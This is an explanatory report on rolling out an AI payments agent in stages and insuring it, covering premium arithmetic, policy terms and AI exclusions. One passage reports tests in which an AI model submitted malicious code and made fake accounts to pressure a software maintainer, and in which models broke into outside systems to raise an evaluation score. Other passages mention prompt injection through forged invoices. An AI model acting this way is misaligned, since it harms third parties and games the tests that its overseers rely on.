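The government and Anthropic had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be to justify a halt. Anthropic has since proposed one that scores a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If the two sides had agreed on such a scale before the launch, they would have had less to argue about, though they might still have disagreed about the score. The payments company can avoid another of Anthropic's difficulties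 by making sure it can suspend part of the service, such as payments to one group of suppliers, without stopping the rest.

### Cruise's driverless taxis

In August 2023 California's utilities regulator voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. That month one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet in the city. On 2 October a car hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran over her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, which was meant as a safety manoeuvre.

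The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced the suspension of Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. Within days, Cruise grounded all its driverless vehicles, including those in cities it had been expanding into (Fortune, 2023). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

Halving the fleet reduced the expected number of accidents, but it would not stop a car from pulling over with a person underneath it. After a failure, a company has to find out whether a smaller deployment would fix the cause. For the payments agent, lowering the cap limits the loss from a misread amount, but if the failure came from a hidden command in an invoice, the company has to halt the agent until someone fixes the vulnerability.

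The regulator also accused Cruise of initially withholding the part of the crash video that showed the dragging, Smart Cities Dive reported. Cruise told VentureBeat that it had shown officials the full video the day after the crash. Whoever was right, a stopping rule is of little use if the people who decide whether to stop depend on the operator for the facts. The finance director should get the agent's payment logs and the suppliers' complaints directly, not through the vendor or the project team.

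### When waiting is worth it

Economists have studied a similar choice for whole economies. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster comes, some of the industries that use the technology will be unable to give it up. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. In the simplest version, an industry should adopt the technology when:

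*N − O > μλη × [O ÷ (ρ − g) + (δ − 1) × N ÷ (ρ − h)]*

*N* and *O* are the industry's output with the new and old technologies, and *h* and *g* are the growth rates of those outputs. The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, μ is the probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would occur if it is harmful, and η is the chance that the industry couldn't switch back. The bracket is the long-run loss, where δ is the yearly damage as a multiple of output and ρ is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future dollar counts than one today.

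In the paper's example, the technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and if it is, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. Industries should start with the least dangerous uses and take about 40 years to adopt it everywhere. Even 20 years without a disaster would lower the probability that it is harmful only to about 8%.

Raising the new technology's growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% lengthens adoption from 40 years to almost 60. Faster growth makes the technology more valuable, but it also makes a permanent disaster worse, and a short delay matters less when the benefits keep growing. The result depends heavily on the 4% discount rate, so these figures are not forecasts. The formula multiplies each dollar of yearly damage by 1 ÷ (discount rate − growth rate), which is about 71 at 2.6% growth and 500 at 3.8%.

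Firms in the model adopt too quickly because they ignore harm to others. One remedy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until a set date. The payments company would bear most of its agent's losses itself, so it has more reason to be careful than a company whose agent mainly endangers its customers.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about harm at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and replaces it with a model in which people discover harm only by using the technology. In his model, the more widely people adopt the technology in the first period, the more likely they are to discover whether it is harmful before the second period.

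Suppose each unit of use brings a benefit of 1, a harmful technology also does damage of 4, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. If there is a 30% chance of harm, the expected damage of 1.2 exceeds the benefit. Full adoption is still the best choice if people can reverse it, because they find out at once and can stop. If they can't reverse it, caution becomes worthwhile even at better odds. With a 20% chance of harm, they should adopt about 69% of the way at first and complete the change only if no harm appears. (Gans's draft misprints the formula for partial adoption, so the 69% comes from its payoff function.)

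The two models differ more in their assumptions about how learning happens than in the value they place on caution, and the payments company can learn in both ways. Simulations and red teams will find many ordinary errors before launch, but only live use will show what real suppliers send and how real criminals behave. That favours starting early on a small scale. Gans (2024) also recommends this in a commentary, calling for small experiments while damage is still easy to limit and for making adoption more reversible.

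In these models, adopting a technology is reversible if the adopter can stop using it, even if the losses can't be recovered. The company can switch off its agent in a minute, but if it has dismissed its invoice clerks, nobody will be left to pay the suppliers. Keeping enough trained clerks through the early stages is therefore part of the cost of reversibility.

### What a clean stage can miss

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 payments has a 14% chance of appearing in a stage of 15,000 payments, but an 86% chance of appearing in a year of full use. A stage long enough to reliably reveal such failures would be impractical, so the company still needs a cap on losses after the rollout is complete.

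Early users are rarely typical. Anthropic asked for trusted testers whose work wasn't safety-critical and advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites. These sensible precautions meant the pilot produced little evidence about the uses where a mistake would do the most harm. Forgers may also ignore an agent that can send only $1,000, then target it once the cap reaches $15,000. Before each increase, the company should have its red team attack the agent with the new limits in place.

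Some harm is discovered only after the stage has ended. If staff take a month on average to discover a wrongful payment, they will have found only about a third of the errors from a four-week stage by its last day. The company would then count one failure instead of three and set the cap at $3,200 instead of $1,900. It can avoid this by counting a payment as clean only once the supplier's next monthly statement agrees with it, which would delay the $5,000 cap by about a month. The doctors who tested TGN1412 made a similar mistake when they didn't wait to see how the first volunteer reacted.

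Tests can themselves cause losses. In a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though the institute reported no harm. OpenAI's models broke into outside companies' systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused model training as a result. The payments company should run its red-team exercises on a copy of the agent that can reach only a separate account holding a few hundred dollars, not the $2 million.

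Commercial pressure tends to shorten stages. When Anthropic expanded access to Mythos Preview, it expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A developer in that position loses more of its lead with each month of caution, and the delay may protect the public less if a rival releases something similar anyway.

In a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed applying the same idea to development, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also postponed training its next model in order to improve security and alignment,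 and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related projects. A fixed wait sets how long a stage lasts but not what results the model must achieve, so it reduces risk only if people use the time to test the model and a bad result can extend the wait.

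## Setting the premium and the terms of a policy

Some loss will remain however carefully the payments company widens its deployment, and the company may want to pay an insurer to cover part of it. The insurer has to set a price from the same 3,000 clean simulated payments. Because that price could easily be wrong, the insurer also has to write terms that limit how much a wrong price can cost.

### From expected loss to premium

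The first case is ordinary errors with no human review. Under a uniform prior, the clean test gives an average of about 67 wrongful payments a year, which would cost about $26,650 at $400 each. The insurer then adds a risk load. One simple rule is to charge a quarter of the gap between this expected loss and the $80,000 loss at the 95% upper bound. The gap is about $53,350, so the load is about $13,340 and the total is about $40,000.

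The insurer also has to pay brokers and claims staff, and it wants a profit. If these take 35% of the premium, the $40,000 has to be the other 65%:

*premium = (expected loss + risk load) ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ $40,000 ÷ 0.65 ≈ $61,500*

Adding 35% to $40,000 would give a premium of only $54,000, which would leave about $4,900 too little after expenses and profit. At $61,500, expected claims are 43% of the premium, within the 40% to 60% that cyber insurers usually aim for.

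The Jeffreys prior halves the expected loss to about $13,330. This widens the gap to $80,000, so the load rises to $16,670 and the premium comes to about $46,000. The uniform prior therefore makes the policy a third more expensive, although both insurers have seen the same test. If the second insurer also used the Jeffreys prior's upper bound (128 errors a year), its premium would fall to about $35,000.

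The quarter is also a convention. In *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) interviewed actuaries, who described three ways to set a risk load: raise the expected loss by some percentage, add a multiple of its standard deviation or variance, or charge enough to keep the chance of exhausting the insurer's reserves below a fixed level. The actuarial literature gives little guidance on what the percentage or multiple should be.

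The standard deviation of the payments agent's yearly loss is about $26,900, and a load of half that is almost the same as a load of a quarter of the gap. Nearly all of this spread comes from not knowing the failure rate. If the insurer knew that the agent averaged 67 errors a year, the standard deviation from luck alone would be only about $3,300. Xu and colleagues add a share of the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, which makes cover for rare, large losses more expensive than cover for small, steady ones.

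### A formula based on test results

Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, propose a "schematic" formula for the whole premium:

*premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)*

The first three terms give the expected loss. Probability comes from performance evaluations until claims data exist. "System" adjusts for the agent's design and safeguards, "sector" adjusts for the industry, and "accumulation" adds a load for losses that hit many customers at once. The paper doesn't suggest values for these factors, but it reports that cyber insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and that premiums for the best and worst nuclear plants have differed by up to about 40%.

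The payments agent's expected loss is again $26,650. With a 25% discount for safeguards, a 20% surcharge for handling money, a 10% accumulation load and a 10% profit margin, the formula gives about $29,300, less than half of the $61,500 premium. The discount, surcharge and accumulation load nearly cancel out, so the difference arises because the formula has no term for expenses and no load for doubt about the failure rate. Including expenses in the denominator raises the result to about $40,600. Almost all of the remaining gap is due to the missing risk load, which an insurer shouldn't leave out when its estimate is based on only 3,000 trials.

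The formula can also count a safeguard twice, if the insurer measures the failure rate with the guardrails on and then gives a discount for having them. In the earlier near-miss example, an automated check cut errors from 800 a year to 16. An evaluation of the whole system would already have measured 16, so a 25% discount for the check would set the price as if there were only 12.

Double counting could also raise the price. If the insurer took its severity figure from misdirected payments, that figure already reflects the cost of mistakes in finance, and a finance surcharge would count that cost again.

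A discount makes sense for a safeguard that the evaluation never exercised. Trout and colleagues give the example of defences against prompt injection. Some separate instructions from data by design and give firm guarantees, while others look for suspicious text and a creative attacker can get past them. Both kinds would score the same on 3,000 honest invoices, so the insurer has to price the difference separately. To check for double counting, it could run part of the evaluation with each safeguard switched off and see how far the failure rate rises.

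### What insurers charge for not knowing

Economists call a risk "ambiguous" when nobody is sure of its probability, and several experiments have measured how much more insurers charge for such risks. Hogarth and Kunreuther sent questionnaires to 1,165 North American actuaries, and 469 answered the part about warranties. They advised an imaginary computer maker on the price of a one-year warranty for a component that cost $100 to repair. The researchers varied the chance of a breakdown (0.1%, 1% or 10%) and the number of computers (10,000 or 100,000). In some versions experts agreed on the chance, while in others they disagreed and the actuary got the same figure as a "best estimate" that deserved little confidence. Breakdowns were either independent or caused by a manufacturing flaw that would affect every computer or none.

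When breakdowns were independent, the expected loss averaged 85% of the quoted price if the experts agreed and 56% if they didn't. With a shared flaw, the averages were 60% and 36%. Six actuaries refused to offer cover, and five of them had been given the version with both a shared flaw and disagreeing experts, which is the closest of the four to an AI agent. Some actuaries showed their calculations on the form. One charged exactly the expected loss when the probability was unambiguous, but multiplied it by 1.25 when the probability was ambiguous and labelled that number "Conf factor".

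In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) added surveys of reinsurers and of underwriters, who decide whether to offer a policy and at what price. They asked the underwriters to price a 1% chance of a $1 million loss from a leaking underground tank, without including expenses or profit. The expected loss is $10,000.

| | Size of loss known | Size of loss uncertain |
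|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on 1% | $17,500 | $24,400 |
| Experts disagree, best estimate 1% | $27,000 | $32,300 |

An insurer of AI agents is in the bottom right-hand cell. The prices are hypothetical and more than thirty years old, and only 32 underwriters answered the tank questions. Only 9% of the reinsurers surveyed responded, though their prices showed a similar pattern.

A later experiment is weaker evidence of insurers' aversion to ambiguity than it appears. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 US insurance professionals to price $100,000 of damage to a house from flood, hurricane or fire. Two advisers either agreed that the chance was 1%, agreed on a range from 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one saying 0.5% and the other 2%. Average one-year premiums were 25% higher for the range and 30% higher for the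 disagreement than for the agreed 1%. But the midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer indifferent to ambiguity could also have charged 25% more. The researchers adjusted for this and still found a difference, but they adjusted too little, because they put the expected loss at $1,125 instead of $1,250 (1.25% of $100,000). Median premiums rose by 50% or more, which suggests that some aversion to ambiguity would remain after a proper correction.

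**Whether the extra charge is reasonable.** Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 computers, and two equally credible experts put the chance of a breakdown at 10% and 30%. If breakdowns are independent and the insurer knows the true rate is 20%, it should expect 2,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 40. If either expert may be right, it should prepare for about 1,000 or about 3,000, and the standard deviation is about 1,000. An insurer that wants to avoid insolvency has good reason to charge more for this wider spread. But when one flaw breaks every computer or none, the chance of paying for all of them is 20% whether the rate is known or the experts disagree. The actuaries still charged more for disagreement in this case, although standard economic theory gives no reason to.

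Competition is another reason to add a load. Buyers tend to choose the cheapest quote, which often comes from the insurer that most underestimated the risk. Economists call this the winner's curse. The insurer that used the Jeffreys prior would win the payments company's business at $46,000, whether or not that prior was the better one.

Loads can also compound. If an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer each add 25% for the same doubt, the price rises by 95%. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries tell underwriters what they have already added. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1989) reports earlier experiments in which people setting prices as firms were more averse to ambiguity than people buying as consumers. Some policies may therefore never sell, because the insurer wants to charge more for the ambiguity than the customer will pay.

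In interviews, reinsurers said they would probably still cover an unfamiliar risk, or one that experts disagreed about, but might charge more. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected they hadn't been told something important. On that evidence, a company that admits its failure rate could be anywhere up to 0.1% would get an expensive quote, and one that can't say which model its agent runs on might not get a quote at all.

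### One fault, many claims

An insurer with 1,000 policyholders, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $3.1 million, so a $20 million year would be very unusual. Suppose a fault in a widely used model also causes a $1 million loss at 300 of these companies once a century on average. This adds only $3 million to the average yearly cost, but in the year it happens the insurer owes $300 million for it, equal to 30 years of ordinary claims.

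Finding more customers helps with the independent losses and does nothing for the shared one:

| Policyholders | Expected independent losses | Standard deviation, as a share of these | Loss from the shared fault | Years of ordinary claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 million | 31% | $300 million | 30 |
| 10,000 | $100 million | 10% | $3 billion | 30 |
| 100,000 | $1 billion | 3% | $30 billion | 30 |

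Xu and colleagues express this as a formula. Let *q* be the yearly chance of the shared fault, *S* the average loss per policyholder in a year when it happens, and *I* the average in any other year. As the number of policyholders grows, the variance of the average loss per policyholder falls towards

*q(1 − q) × (S − I)²*

and no further. Here *q* is 0.01, *S* is 30% of $1 million, or $300,000, and *I* is $10,000. The standard deviation can never fall below about $29,000 per policyholder, more than twice the average yearly cost of $12,900.

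The accumulation factor in Trout and colleagues' formula is a poor way to charge for a shared fault because it multiplies each customer's own expected loss. In the example, the shared fault adds an average of $3,000 a year per policyholder to an expected loss of $10,000, so the factor would be 1.3. A very careful company with an expected loss of $1,000 would then pay only $300 towards the shared fault, although it runs the same model and would lose just as much from the fault. Adding a flat $3,000 to both premiums would be more accurate. The insurer also has to charge for the cost of keeping $300 million available, either as capital or through reinsurance.

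**How concentrated the market is.** Surveys show that a few providers dominate, but differ on which is largest. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic at 32% of business usage, OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%, or 77% in total. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, from the venture capital firm a16z, gives OpenAI about 56% of business spending on models. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*, the 56% figure comes from 100 chief information officers at very large companies, who expected shares of 53% for OpenAI and 18% each for Anthropic and Google in 2026. The results may differ partly because Menlo measured usage and a16z measured spending.

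For an insurer, the largest single share matters more than the total for the top three. A fault that hit every customer of the biggest provider would lead to about 320 claims among 1,000 policyholders using Menlo's figure, or about 560 using a16z's. Many companies also use more than one provider. In a panel of about 1,000 companies that a16z cites, around 85% used OpenAI and about 55% used Anthropic, so at least 40% used both. A second provider may let a company keep working during an outage, but it also exposes the company to that provider's faults.

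These are upper limits, since a fault may affect only one version of a model or one kind of task. Trout and colleagues think that accumulation from AI is currently low, or manageable through exclusions, because most deployments are still narrow. They expect that to change quickly.

### Terms that limit the cost of a wrong price

An insurer that can't estimate a risk well can still decide how much of it to accept. The table shows how the usual terms might look in a policy for the payments agent.

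| Term | In this policy | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | The company bears the first $5,000 of each loss | Frequent small claims |
| Limit | The insurer pays at most $150,000 a year | Losses far above the estimate |
| Sublimit | At most $50,000 of that is for faults in the provider's model | One fault hitting many customers |
| Coinsurance | The company bears 10% of each loss above the retention | Carelessness about large losses |
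| Scheduled systems | Cover applies only to the agent, model version, tools and payment caps that the policy lists | New uses that nobody has priced |
| Notice of model changes | The company tells the insurer before a new version sends money | Cover for an untested agent |
| Exclusion of upstream failures | No cover at all for faults in the provider's model, as an alternative to the sublimit | One fault hitting many customers |
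| Shared reinsurance | Reinsurers take 60% of the premiums and 60% of the losses | More loss than one insurer can bear |
| Repricing | The premium changes after each quarterly test | A price based on an outdated test |

With a $5,000 retention, the policy no longer covers ordinary $400 errors. That suits the company, which would otherwise pay $61,500 to avoid a fairly steady loss of about $26,650. The policy still covers fraud. When a forger takes $75,000, the company bears the first $5,000 and 10% of the other $70,000, and the insurer pays $63,000. The earlier expert estimates averaged 0.75 frauds a year, or 0.15 if reviewers stop four in five. With the same rule for the risk load and the same 35% for expenses and profit, the premium is about $25,000. This price is much less certain than the first because it depends on the experts' guesses and on how many frauds the reviewers stop.

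With a retention, the insurer's payment also depends on what counts as one loss. Suppose a faulty update leads the agent to make 200 wrongful payments of $400. If each is a separate loss, each falls within the retention and the insurer pays nothing. If they are a single loss of $80,000, the insurer owes $67,500, unless the sublimit for faults in the provider's model applies. Policies set out which losses count as one in aggregation clauses, which lawyers have disputed for decades. Billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Courts often look at whether losses happened close together in time and place, but this is of little use for software losses. Trout and colleagues suggest that the policy name the unifying cause, for example by stating whether similar errors due to one bad dataset count as one loss.

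**Excluding the provider's faults.** Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from upstream model failures, such as outages, systemic defects and false statements that originate in the model. This takes the $300 million event out of the policy, but it could also take out much of what the payments company wants to insure. When an agent invents a bank account number, the mistake may come from the model, from the company's instructions or from a badly scanned invoice.

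To find out what caused a loss, a claims adjuster might run the same prompts on the bare model, then check the company's instructions, its training data and the documents the agent retrieved. But the model may answer differently the second time, or the provider may have retired that version. Zhu therefore wants policies to require logs, approval records, version histories and evidence of rollbacks, because these records will often determine who was responsible. Trout and colleagues also warn that without such records, the exclusion only moves the uncertainty from the policy wording to the claims process.

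A sublimit causes fewer disputes over whether a loss is covered in full or not at all. If each of the 1,000 policies above paid at most $100,000 for a shared model fault, the $300 million event would cost the insurer $30 million. Customers would bear the other $270 million, which is one argument for public backstops. Xu and colleagues suggest varying the terms with the quality of the evidence: ordinary cover for a logged change to a database, coinsurance and sublimits for claims about a model's output that nobody can fully verify, and a separate layer for faulty model updates.

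**Sharing with reinsurers.** In a quota share, a reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of every premium and every loss. A 60% quota share reduces the insurer's part of the $30 million event to $12 million. Zhu recommends quota shares for early AI portfolios, as well as aggregate cover, in which the reinsurer pays once a year's total losses pass an agreed amount. To price aggregate cover, the reinsurer has to estimate how likely extreme losses are, which is the least understood part of the risk. A quota share doesn't require this estimate because the insurer and reinsurer gain or lose together.

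Zhu also proposes a separate yearly limit for AI losses. Without one, a mistake by the payments agent could use up money the company was relying on to cover a data breach.

### Who buys, and what they do afterwards

Adverse selection can make a correct average price too low. For example, half the applicants might run careful deployments with 25 wrongful payments a year, costing $10,000 in total, and the other half careless ones with 125, costing $50,000. An insurer that couldn't tell them apart would have to charge about $46,000, even without a risk load, and about $77,000 once the careful companies had left.

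The insurer can lower the premium by accepting only applicants whose deployments get through a test of 3,000 payments without a failure. About 69% of the careful deployments would pass, but only 15% of the careless ones. With this requirement, the average loss falls to about $17,300 and the premium to about $27,000. That is much closer to the $15,400 that would be right for a careful company, though still well above it.

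The requirement works only if applicants can't choose which results to submit. A careless company that ran the test ten times would have an 81% chance of at least one clean result. The insurer should therefore commission the test itself or insist on seeing every run. Trout and colleagues similarly complain that applicants often answer questionnaires incorrectly, sometimes on purpose. They suggest lower premiums for companies that give evaluators deeper access to their systems.

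Moral hazard arises after the sale, when a customer takes less care because the insurer will pay. Without insurance, a $4 review is worth its cost for payments above $4,000 at the upper-bound failure rate. But with a $1,000 retention and no coinsurance, the company could lose at most $1,000 on any payment, or $1 on average at that rate, so it would have no financial reason to review anything. With the $5,000 retention and 10% coinsurance, it could lose $5,500 on a $10,000 payment, or $5.50 on average, so the review is still worth its cost.

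These terms may not be enough if the company is more optimistic about its agent. At the Jeffreys average of about one failure in 6,000 payments, an unreviewed $75,000 payment costs an uninsured company $12.50 on average and an insured one $2, so the insured company would skip a review that is worth three times its cost. An insurer that relied on reviews when it set the price should make them a condition of cover and check the approval logs.

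Conditions like these may also reduce losses, but the evidence from cyber insurance is mixed. Trout and colleagues compare the five best and five worst performers among the 20 largest US cyber insurers. The gap between the two groups' loss ratios widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware surged. Trout and colleagues credit stricter selection and better loss control. However, sorting insurers by their results guarantees a gap, and with only five insurers in each group, a few large claims could widen it. They also cite a German survey in which insured businesses' cyber losses grew by about 70% in four years, against 250% for the economy as a whole, but businesses that buy insurance may already have been more careful. Many scholars doubt that cyber insurers have improved security much, and insurance against crime can even attract criminals, who know that an insured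 victim can pay.

### Retesting during the policy

An agent described in a yearly questionnaire may have changed or been replaced by the time of a claim. Trout and colleagues recommend quarterly tests, which would keep the description current, and a yearly audit of all of a customer's controls. Each audit could have two rounds, with time between them for the customer to fix any problems found in the first. Customers who fix the problems would keep their terms, while the others would pay a higher premium or lose their cover at renewal.

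The premium rule from the start of this section shows what quarterly repricing would mean for ordinary errors:

| Test record | Yearly premium |
|---|---|
| No failures in 3,000 payments | $61,500 |
| Second clean test of the same version (none in 6,000) | $30,800 |
| One failure in the second test (one in 6,000) | $55,000 |
| New version, one failure in 3,000 | $110,000 |

A single wrongful payment can nearly double the premium, or more than triple it after a model change. Yet an agent as accurate as the company's clerks would have a 45% chance of at least one failure in any test of 3,000 payments. Prices based on such small tests will jump around even if the agent never changes. The insurer could require larger tests, or give each new result a partial credibility weight and keep part of the old price. It could also limit how far the premium may move in one quarter, but it would then react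 slowly to an agent that really has become worse.

Running all these tests is expensive for a small customer. Trout and colleagues expect insurers eventually to get much of the information from model providers and cloud companies, as some cyber insurers already do. A provider could report which version a customer uses, whether its content filters are on, and how often the agent sends money or changes outside systems. The insurer would learn about a model change even if the payments company forgot to report it. But a provider sees only the requests that reach its model and can't tell whether a payment went to the right supplier, so the insurer would still need the company's own records to count failures.

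## Checking what insurance covers AI agents at the end of 2026

Before the payments company buys a new policy, it should find out whether its existing ones would pay for the agent's mistakes. Insurers give little guidance on this. In a September 2026 report, the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss: a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that costs an outsider money, and an outage at an AI provider. They said each would involve different policies but didn't specify which (Hinton, 2026, *One AI Failure, Four Policies*). The company therefore has to match losses to policies itself.

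### Policies the company already has

The table does this for five possible losses. It follows common wordings, and the company's own policies may differ.

| Loss | Policy to check | What it usually requires | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads an invoice and overpays | None obvious | An outside criminal, or a claim by someone else | The company harmed itself |
| A forged invoice takes $75,000 | Crime, then cyber | A deceived employee, or a security breach | The forger may have deceived only the agent |
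| The agent emails one supplier's bank details to another | Cyber | A security or privacy breach | The agent had permission to read the data and send emails |
| The agent tells other firms that an honest supplier is a fraud | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation | New AI exclusions |
| A client loses money because the agent paid the client's bills wrongly | Professional or technology liability | A mistake in a service for a client | No cover when the company pays its own bills |

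The gap in cover for ordinary errors hardly matters when each one costs $400, but it would also leave the company to bear the whole $2.4 million from a year of 3% overpayments. A lawyer interviewed in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026) lists model failures over time and vendor outages among the gaps in cover.

The company most wants to insure against the forged invoice, but coverage is doubtful under both cyber and crime policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* treats it as an open question whether prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System" under a cyber policy. Crime policies often require the criminal to deceive an employee. The company probably meets that condition if a clerk reviewed and approved the invoice, but it may not if only the agent read it. If the company raises the review threshold, clerks will check fewer invoices, so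 its insurance could cover fewer forgeries.

Technology errors and omissions (tech E&O) insurance could cover liability from software failures, according to the law firm Fenwick. But Armilla, which sells AI insurance, points out that many businesses have no general E&O policy, so they may have no cover when an AI system they built themselves goes wrong.

### Exclusions

Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add three standard AI exclusions to general liability policies. The exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, which drafts the policy forms most of these insurers build on. Jergler (2026) gives Verisk's description in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*.

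| Form | What it excludes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the separate cover for products and completed work |

CG 40 47 defines generative AI broadly, as any machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). This definition covers any agent that runs on a language model. Lyons expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach. For example, if a clerk asks a chatbot to polish a letter and the letter is defamatory, the insurer and the company could disagree about whether the injury arose out of generative AI.

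The payments company loses very little cover under these forms, because general liability insurance never covered money sent to the wrong account. It would lose cover for the false accusation against a supplier. A manufacturer that used generative AI to design a machine would lose far more if the machine injured someone.

W. R. Berkley, a US specialty insurer, has filed a much broader exclusion, form PC 51380, for E&O, fiduciary, and directors' and officers' (D&O) policies. D&O policies cover managers sued over their decisions. The exclusion extends to the use and development of AI, vendor relationships, staff training, internal policies, and public statements about AI. It would probably apply if shareholders sued the payments company's directors for failing to supervise the agent. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares public descriptions of 26 insurance products and exclusions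 with 55 AI threats, and finds that Berkley's form excludes 39 of them. It counts only three for the ISO forms, but that is a cautious reading, and the forms could exclude many more if a court read "arising out of" broadly.

It is not known how many policies contain these exclusions. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026 by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, draws on insurers' filings with US state regulators. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, ISO's forms in general appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the AI exclusions. An insurance lawyer quoted by Jergler has seen more insurers file to use them. AIG and Great American have also sought clearance for AI exclusions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers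 move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. A filing allows an insurer to use a wording but doesn't add it to any policy, so the company should check its own policies for the form numbers at each renewal.

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. His colleague Nick Studer argued that where AI only adds to an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. For example, a forged invoice might succeed because a criminal hacked a supplier's email, a clerk didn't phone to check and the AI agent accepted the new bank details. Under a broad exclusion, the company could then lose its cover for the whole fraud. Marsh has a commercial reason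 to oppose exclusions, since brokers earn money by arranging cover, but the problem of separating causes is real. Doyle also said there had been "very limited claim activity to date", which suggests that insurers are adding exclusions more out of fear of future losses than in response to claims they have paid.

### Policies that do not mention AI

Most insurers neither expressly cover nor expressly exclude AI, according to the RAND study. Romanosky and Robinson used insurers' filings to identify those that exclude AI and inferred that the rest are silent, so the exact size of the silent group is uncertain. They conclude that a silent policy may still cover AI losses but makes disputes more likely. The company would find out what such a policy covers only after a loss, when the insurer has the most reason to read the wording narrowly.

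Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic and predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because several kinds of silent policy already cover it. They expect express AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, from small beginnings to a $16.6 billion business in the US. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, instead describes insurers pulling back from AI. Even if Abraham and Sharkey are right about liability, which concerns claims by other people, that wouldn't help the payments company much, because its largest likely losses are of its own money.

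The company can reduce the doubt by describing the forged invoice and the leaked bank details to its insurers and asking them to confirm in writing whether each would be covered. Asking carries some risk, because an insurer that hadn't thought about the agent might add an exclusion at the next renewal. But the company would then know about the gap while it still had time to buy other cover.

### Policies that expressly cover AI

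The policy that best fits the payments company is not available until 1 January 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes cover for small and medium-sized businesses that pays out after an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, producing inaccurate output or being manipulated. The policy can cover "direct transaction loss", meaning money the business can't recover after manipulation, an unapproved action or a control failure.

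A successful forgery seems to qualify, but a misread invoice might not, because the agent had permission to pay and nobody manipulated it. The company would need to ask whether paying a wrong amount below the review threshold counts as a control failure, and whether a business that pays suppliers $80 million a year is small enough to apply.

Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover per organisation, and its list of covered failures includes incorrect decisions and improper tool use by agents (Armilla, 2026). However, every item on the list concerns a claim or an investigation by someone else. If the agent sends $75,000 of the company's own money to a forger, nobody has a claim against the company, so the policy may pay nothing. It would be more useful to a firm whose agent pays bills for clients.

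Armilla and the insurer Chaucer also sell a combined package called Vanguard AI. Armilla (2026) explains that Chaucer's part covers cyberattacks, outages and failures of technology services, while Armilla's part covers liability for an AI system's errors or actions when no cyber event has occurred. If a loss involves both, rules agreed in advance divide it according to the harm, so the customer shouldn't have to wait while two insurers argue over who pays.

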